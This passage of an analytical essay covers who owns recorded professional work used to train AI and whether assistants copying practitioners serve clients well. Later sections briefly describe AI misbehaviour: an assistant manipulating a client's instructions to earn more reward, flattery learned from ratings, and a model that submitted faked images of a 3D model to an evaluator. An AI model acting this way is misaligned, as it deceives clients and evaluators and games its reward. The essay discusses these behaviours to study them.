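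On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several other bills on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists a ban on using AI to fire people without human oversight and limits on software that infers workers' emotions, but no law on training AI. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed hardest for.

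In November 2026, a bankruptcy judge let Google buy data on the former employees of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May, for $10 million. Google plans to use the data to train AI. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. Google is therefore paying about 1.7 cents a message. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor review the de-identified data. Smalley mentions no payment to the employees.

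The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in the case that if employers can sell such data, they will be "encouraged to collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely" (EPIC, *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*). Lawmakers in Washington State have now proposed a bill to ban such sales, even of de-identified records. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, says that current law lets an employer treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs" (Wilkins 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Wilkins describes the bill mainly as a limit on sales and transfers, but also as a ban on employers training their own AI on the data. Which description is right matters to a company like Meta, which wanted to train its own models.

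### Who owns a click

Privacy law governs what a company may do with information about a person. Ownership is a separate matter, and copyright is the usual place to start. Under the American "work made for hire" rule, the law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create as part of their jobs, and the employer owns the copyright.

Freelancers usually keep their copyright. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a charity that had commissioned a statue was not the sculptor's employer, so the statue was not a work made for hire on that basis. Commissioned work can qualify only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as a translation or part of a film, and both sides agree in writing. A logo generally doesn't fit any of them, so a client who wants the copyright needs the designer to sign it over.

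These rules apply to the logo, but a record that the designer clicked "align left" at 10:42 is unlikely to be protected by copyright. American copyright protects original expression and excludes facts and methods of working. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical phone directory, however much effort had gone into it, because its publisher had made no creative choices. A click log is similar because it lists events in order and software compiles it automatically.

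A screen recording shows the work itself, so copying the recording may also copy a protected design. Somebody who carefully selects and arranges thousands of recordings might own a thin copyright in the selection. Europe has a separate database right, which protects investment in obtaining existing data but not in creating new data. Lawyers could argue over whether a company that records clicks is obtaining data or creating it.

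In practice, whoever holds a click log controls it through secrecy and contracts. An employer's contract with its software supplier may matter more than any court ruling on authorship.

### A designer's sense of layout

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employer's click logs and a model trained on them could both qualify, but the skill of the person whose clicks were logged does not.

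American courts have long let employees take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, even if they learned it at the old employer's expense. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), a chemist developed formulas for a maker of cleaning and polishing products, then joined one of its customers. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let him go on using what he knew because he had worked out the formulas with his own skill, and his employer had not confided them to him. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive likewise protects employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in their normal work.

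Suppose Lena has spent six years laying out catalogue pages for a furniture retailer. She knows without thinking how large to make a sofa and how much white space to leave around it. The retailer recorded her edits and trained a layout model on them, and she is now joining a rival.

| | What Lena may do | What the retailer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Her sense of layout | Use it anywhere | Hire someone else with a similar sense |
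| Finished pages | Show them only with permission | Keep and reuse them |
| Sales tests of different layouts | Nothing, even from memory | Keep them secret |
| The click log | Ask for her personal data where the law allows | Keep it, if the recording was lawful |
| The trained model | Nothing | Keep using it |

Skill can be hard to distinguish from a secret. Lena's preference for large photographs is skill if it comes from making a thousand pages, but if it comes from the retailer's confidential test, which showed 8 percent more sales, the test result is probably a secret. She may no longer remember whether the preference or the test came first.

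The general-skill rule limits what an employer can forbid a former employee to do. It gives Lena no right to stop the employer from copying her skill into a model, or to be paid for the copy. The argument that her wages already paid for the work is strong under existing law, although judges developed the rule when an employer generally had to keep an employee to keep using her skill.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who owns recorded skill. *Khan v. Figma* went to arbitration, and the Spirit ruling approved a sale of data without deciding who owned the judgement in the messages. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware held that a start-up had infringed copyright by using summaries of legal points to train a competing search tool, and rejected its fair use defence. Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters' lawyers had written the summaries,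 and the company held the rights. The case concerned written text, and the ruling did not consider any claim by the lawyers themselves.

The retailer could still lose the model if it had recorded Lena unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models says that regulators may order a company to delete a model in serious cases. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. So Lena's best argument may be about how the retailer collected her data. She could also have negotiated a contract in advance that paid her for the model or ended its use when she left.

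### The client's secrets

A client's protection depends heavily on which profession she has hired. American lawyers must keep almost everything about a client's case confidential unless the client gives informed consent or an exception applies. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied this rule to AI in *Formal Opinion 512*. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type and might reveal it to others. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The same reasoning should cover a recorder that captures the lawyer's screen for training, since the information leaves the lawyer's control in much the same way.

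In Germany, breaching professional secrecy can be a crime. A lawyer or doctor may let a software supplier see clients' secrets as far as its services require, if the supplier is bound to secrecy. Training the supplier's own model for other customers is hard to describe as part of those services.

Under HIPAA, the US federal law on health privacy, a software supplier that handles a hospital's patient records may use them only as the law and its contract with the hospital allow. If the contract permits, the supplier can remove identifying details, either by deleting 18 listed types or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to the remaining data, so the supplier can train on it without patients' consent. Because HIPAA protects patients, it gives doctors no say over a model that learns from their orders.

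A patient challenged this kind of sharing in *Dinerstein v. Google*. The University of Chicago had given Google several years of patient records to develop models that predict medical outcomes. The records had no names but included treatment dates and doctors' notes, and the patient argued that Google could use its other data to identify people. In 2023, a federal appeals court dismissed the case because he had not shown that this had happened or was likely to. The ruling makes it hard for patients to sue, because they can rarely find out whether anyone has recognised them from their records in a training set.

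Designers have no comparable legal duty. AIGA, the American professional association for design, asks its members to keep unfinished work and clients' plans confidential, but its standards are voluntary. Clients mainly rely on non-disclosure agreements for protection. If a designer leaves a training setting on and a file showing an unreleased product reaches the tool maker, the client can sue the designer for breaking the agreement. A trade secret claim against the tool maker would be hard to win if the company neither knew nor had reason to know that the file was confidential.

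Couples who hire a wedding retoucher rarely ask for a non-disclosure agreement. In Europe they can still use the GDPR, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data no matter who owns the copyright. They could ask the retoucher which companies received their pictures, then object to those companies using them for training. In most American states, they would have to rely on whatever the retoucher promised them.

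## Whether copying practitioners serves the client

An assistant that copies a retoucher may serve clients badly even if she agreed to the recording, was paid fairly and broke no law. The assistant learns what she did for her clients, and she may have done some of it for her own benefit rather than theirs.

### One edit, two motives

A simple model separates the two. Let $C(a)$ be the client's benefit from an action $a$, $P(a)$ the practitioner's own benefit, and $w$ the weight she gives to the client, from 0 to 1. She picks the action with the highest value of

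$$U(a) = w\,C(a) + (1-w)\,P(a)$$

Late on a Friday, a retoucher has to choose between a light edit that takes five minutes and a heavy one that takes an hour. Her current clients, a couple, dislike heavy retouching, but her next clients want magazine-smooth skin. The table gives invented benefit scores out of ten and the value of $U$ for a devoted retoucher ($w = 0.9$) and a self-interested one ($w = 0.1$).

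| Couple and edit | Couple's benefit | Retoucher's benefit | U if devoted | U if self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First couple, light edit | 8 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| First couple, heavy edit | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Second couple, light edit | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Second couple, heavy edit | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 2.7 |

Both retouchers choose the light edit for the first couple. Their traces could match on every slider setting, even though one retoucher was thinking of the couple and the other was thinking of her dinner.

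The second couple's job would distinguish a devoted retoucher from a self-interested one, since only a retoucher with $w$ above about 0.58 makes the heavy edit. But an observer has to know what that couple wanted, because two light edits could come from a self-interested retoucher or from a devoted one whose clients both liked a natural look.

The self-interested retoucher skipped the heavy edit to save an hour. An assistant that copies her would skip it too, and the second couple would miss out on an edit that software could make in seconds.

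### Why more recordings don't help

The model assumes that the retoucher always picks the option that best fits her own preferences, but people get tired, misjudge and forget. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption.

They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. A retoucher's light edits could therefore come from someone who wants happy couples and is good at pleasing them, someone who wants to go home early, or someone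 who wants ugly pictures but always fails to make them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the last explanation, absurd as it is, by the usual method of preferring simpler ones. If an observer reverses both the person's wants and her way of pursuing them, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the explanation gets hardly any longer. One of the simplest explanations is that she wants to do exactly what she does, in which case nothing she does counts as a mistake.

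More data wouldn't help either, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The weaker part of the result is the claim that a sensible account of someone's motives is more complicated than the absurd ones. It rests on informal arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture.

The paper doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share what it calls "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A developer has to supply such assumptions too. RetouchIQ's developers, for example, assumed that each user's own edit was the best one, though nothing in the recordings established this.

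### When the seller knows better than the buyer

None of this would matter much if practitioners' interests nearly always matched their clients'. Economists have studied one large group of services where they often don't. A driver whose car makes a strange noise has to ask the mechanic both what is wrong and what to buy. Services like this, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, are credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish the ways such a sale can go wrong:

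- undertreatment: the customer needs an expensive repair and gets a cheap one
- overtreatment: the customer needs a cheap repair and gets an expensive one
- overcharging: the customer needs and gets a cheap repair but pays for an expensive one

A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways the comparison missed. Other research found that the frequency of caesarean births responds to the difference in fees between caesarean and ordinary births, and that 10 percent more surgeons per head means about 3 percent more operations. A surgeon who operates more may sincerely believe in operating, but an AI assistant trained on her orders would still learn to recommend the extra operations.

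How a dishonest mechanic cheats depends on what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car works but can't see what the mechanic did, the mechanic makes the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one, since doing the expensive repair would only waste his own money. If the customer can inspect the work, for instance by asking for the replaced part, the mechanic can't bill for a repair he didn't make, so he is tempted to make unnecessary repairs instead.

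Like the replaced part, a detailed trace is evidence of what work was done. It could show that a designer billed for ten hours and worked for four. But it wouldn't show whether the client needed the work, and by Dulleck and Kerschbamer's reasoning, making the work easier to check could push cheating towards overtreatment, where the professional does more than the client needs. In that case, a developer who trained on the trace would be training on work that was actually done, and done competently, but was unnecessary.

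In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can keep experts honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, it must be impractical to get a diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and either the customer must be able to check what the expert did or the law must make the expert liable for doing too little. Sellers then have a reason to set prices that leave them nothing to gain from dishonesty, for example by earning the same profit on every repair. This suggests that developers could take the fairly easy precaution of preferring records from practitioners whose pay doesn't depend on what they recommend.

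### How estate agents sell their own houses

Estate agents provide an unusually direct test because they sometimes sell their own houses. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared those sales with sales that agents handled for clients. After adjusting for recorded differences between the houses, it found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

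An agent might rush a client because of how her commission works. Holding out for an offer 3.7 percent higher on a $300,000 house would add $11,100 to the price. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price would earn about $167 of that, and would lose $333 overall if the extra showings took $500 worth of her time. When she sells her own house, she keeps nearly all of the $11,100.

With these invented costs, though, an agent would hold out for her client even if she gave the client's interests a weight of only about 3 percent. It is hard to believe that most agents care less than that, so other factors probably contribute to the gap. Agents may keep their own houses in better condition than the sales records show. Some clients need to move quickly, and for them an early sale at a lower price may be the right advice.

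Even so, Levitt and Syverson's result is what one would expect if agents encourage clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. An assistant trained on agents' recommendations to clients would learn to advise taking the offer, while one trained on agents' sales of their own homes might well learn to advise waiting.

### When a practitioner is right to resist

Practitioners can depart from a client's wishes to follow the standards of their work, and not only out of selfishness, as the model has assumed so far. A doctor refuses antibiotics for a cold, and a web designer keeps the text dark enough to read although the client prefers pale grey. Some of these standards protect the client, and others protect other people, such as the website's visitors.

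*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a philosophical case for building AI this way. It argues that preferences are a poor foundation because they derive from people's values and reasons, change over time, and sometimes don't exist yet. It proposes that an AI system instead follow the norms that fit its role. A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, who admits being unsure what someone wants, puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, and may refuse to harm others. If a couple can't decide between a grainy film look and a clean one, a good assistant explains the difference and lets them choose.

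The paper adds that developers already do some of this without describing it that way. They usually ask people rating a chatbot's answers whether an answer is helpful or follows the instructions. Raters are therefore judging the answer against a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

A trace doesn't show whether a practice is a professional standard or a way of exploiting clients. A mechanic who insists on an extra brake test may be careful or may be padding the bill, and the log would look the same either way. Professions also write many of their own rules, and a rule that protects clients can also protect members' incomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves society to decide collectively what the norms for assistants should be. A developer could start from published standards in medicine or law, but retouching has far fewer written standards.

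### Models that beat the people they copy

There is also good evidence that a copy can do better than the original. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from personality-test results how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

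He then compared the psychologists' judgements and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. 86 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
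| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best possible weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored or tired rates the same results differently on different days, and the formula doesn't. But the formula also loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express. The net gain is

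$$G R_e (1 - R_s) - N\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ (0.46) is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, $R_s$ (0.77) is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, $G$ (0.68) is how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with the best one, and $N$ (0.08) measures the useful insight that the weighted sums miss. With these averages, consistency added about 0.07 and losing the insight subtracted about 0.05. The psychologists therefore had some skill, perhaps tacit, that the formula missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that skill raised it.

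It is unclear how much of the gain came from the psychologists' own weighting. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) reported that even randomly weighted sums did better than real judges. An expert's main contribution to such a formula may be knowing which signs to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

Modern models can gain in the same way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next move in games by chess players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at a rating of about 1,500. It did so only when it played its most probable moves instead of picking moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. If 40 percent of weak players find the best move and the others spread their choices over six bad ones, the best move is still the most popular. A model that always plays the most popular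 move avoids those mistakes. A version trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the games.

This works because every chess player wants to win and each makes different mistakes. But a model still copies the mistakes that people share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the information, a model of them will have the same ones. A model of the emergency doctors who put too much weight on chest pain would do the same.

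Copying practitioners also preserves any bias that comes from their shared self-interest, and can make it worse. If 60 percent of estate agents tell clients to accept an early offer, a model that always gives the most common advice will give it to every client. Removing the inconsistency between agents then leaves the 40 percent of clients who would have been told to wait worse off.

### Recording the brief

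The most obvious remedy is to save the client's request with the trace, as OpenAI asked its contractors to do with past work. A note saying "smooth skin, please" would have distinguished the two retouchers on that Friday evening.

It helps less with credence goods, because the client doesn't know what to ask for. A car owner who can only report a strange noise leaves the mechanic to decide what work the car needs.

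A practitioner can also shape the brief. The self-interested retoucher might talk the second couple into a natural look before they write anything down, and the record would then show a request that she fulfilled perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the same temptation for an AI system. Let $R(s_t, c_t)$ be the reward for the situation $s_t$ under the instruction $c_t$ in force at the time. A system that cares about its total reward,

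$$\sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

can raise it by doing the job better or by getting an easier instruction. If smooth skin usually earns an assistant 6 points and a natural look earns 9, changing the couple's mind is worth 3 points before it has edited anything.

The paper proposes a system that works hard under whatever instruction it has but doesn't rank one series of instructions above another, so it has nothing to gain by influencing which instructions it gets. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Meanwhile, a developer could at least have the client write the request before talking to the practitioner or the assistant.

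### What client ratings reward

Ratings record the client's opinion directly, unlike a programmer's acceptance of a suggestion. They suit services whose results the client can judge, such as wedding photography, where the couple know whether they like the pictures.

After a repair, a car owner knows only whether the noise has stopped. If the mechanic replaced the engine when an adjustment would have been enough, the car runs well and the owner may give five stars. Ratings can reveal undertreatment, because the noise comes back, but they reveal almost no overtreatment.

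Client ratings can also reward flattery. A design assistant, for example, could warn a client that her new logo will be illegible on a phone, or tell her it looks wonderful. If the warning gets 3.9 stars on average and the compliment 4.6, training on ratings teaches the assistant to give compliments. Flattery is a familiar problem in chatbots, and a service trained on the work of human practitioners would start with many examples of people charming their clients.

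Asking clients for ratings later would help, because a client whose logo has been on thousands of phones for six months may wish somebody had warned her. The wording matters too, since she may answer "Were you happy with the service?" differently from "Could your customers read it?" But few people respond to late requests, and those who have forgotten the details may just repeat their first impression. Even a late rating may not help when an operation was unnecessary, because the patient never finds out that it was.

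### Work done for oneself

The estate-agent study suggests a test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. A practitioner working for herself is also the client, so she has no conflict of interest, and her choices show what she thinks is best when her own money or health is at stake. A developer could compare how programmers write code for their own projects and for employers, or which tests doctors order for their own families and for strangers.

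A gap would be a warning about the whole set of traces, but it wouldn't show which actions to discard. Practitioners' own needs also differ from their clients'. A photographer might spend a week perfecting her own wedding album, when most couples would rather have theirs by the end of the month. A programmer may skip tests on a hobby project that nobody else uses, but a model that learned to do the same would serve a bank badly.

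Such records are also scarce and more private than most. A doctor who learned that a company was studying the test results of the children she treats might reasonably object, and she might also start ordering tests differently.

### An assistant trained on and for one person

Another way to make the practitioner and the client the same person is to train an assistant on one person's records and have it serve only that person. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) built models that predict what someone will do next on their phone. They collected a month of screenshots from each of 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use in all, and had an AI model turn them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions.

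The predictor reads the person's last 16 actions, searches its notes on their past behaviour, and predicts the next eight. Another AI model then compares the prediction with what the person did, and the closer the match, the higher the reward.

A separate model for each person scored an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, a general model given examples from the person's history. About 17 percent of the predictions were broadly right, rising to 26 percent among those the model was most confident about. When a single model learned from ten people and was tested on five others, its lead over the best alternative was 13 percent, compared with 39 percent for the separate models. Individual habits therefore seem to matter a good deal.

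Shaikh and colleagues also released a simple assistant that carries out the predicted actions. They recognise that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps her procrastinate. They compare this problem to flattery by chatbots and to social media feeds that show people more of what they already look at.

So the conflict of interest also arises within one person. A user wants another video tonight, but on Thursday she will want a finished report. Her phone records what she did tonight. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that whether this was her preference or a lapse can't be determined from behaviour, though here somebody can ask her. Shaikh and colleagues suggest adapting methods that steer social media feeds using people's answers to questions about their values.

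For professional work, a personal assistant solves the problem only for the person it learns from. An assistant trained on a wedding retoucher's work would presumably serve the retoucher. The couple would need their own assistant, but they have never edited a wedding photograph, so it would have no editing of theirs to learn from.

### Whether a reasonable client would accept the work

A developer can also judge what the practitioner delivered and ignore how she worked. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for AI agents. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on a later round of results, the index contains 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each includes the client's brief and accompanying files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a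 professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The agents' setup improved along with the models. By July, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times its rivals' limit.

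A test like this avoids much of the trouble with motives, because it gives an agent no credit for imitating a practitioner's shortcuts. But the comparison piece is one freelancer's work, so her taste may influence the verdict, as retoucher C's did in photo editing. A "reasonable client" is also an average, so the test may misjudge work for people with unusual wishes, like the couple with the faded family print, who wanted something most clients would send back. And the evaluators cannot tell whether the client needed the project.

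The human evaluators are expensive, but AI judges were a poor substitute. 新智元 reports that automated judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell. Using such a judge as the reward would train agents to produce convincing fakes.

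Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested AI models on work for which it is the client. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the employee standard. These results don't contradict the index's, because the tasks and the standard are different. Epoch can judge the work well because its staff know how to do it, an advantage that a patient or a car owner doesn't have.
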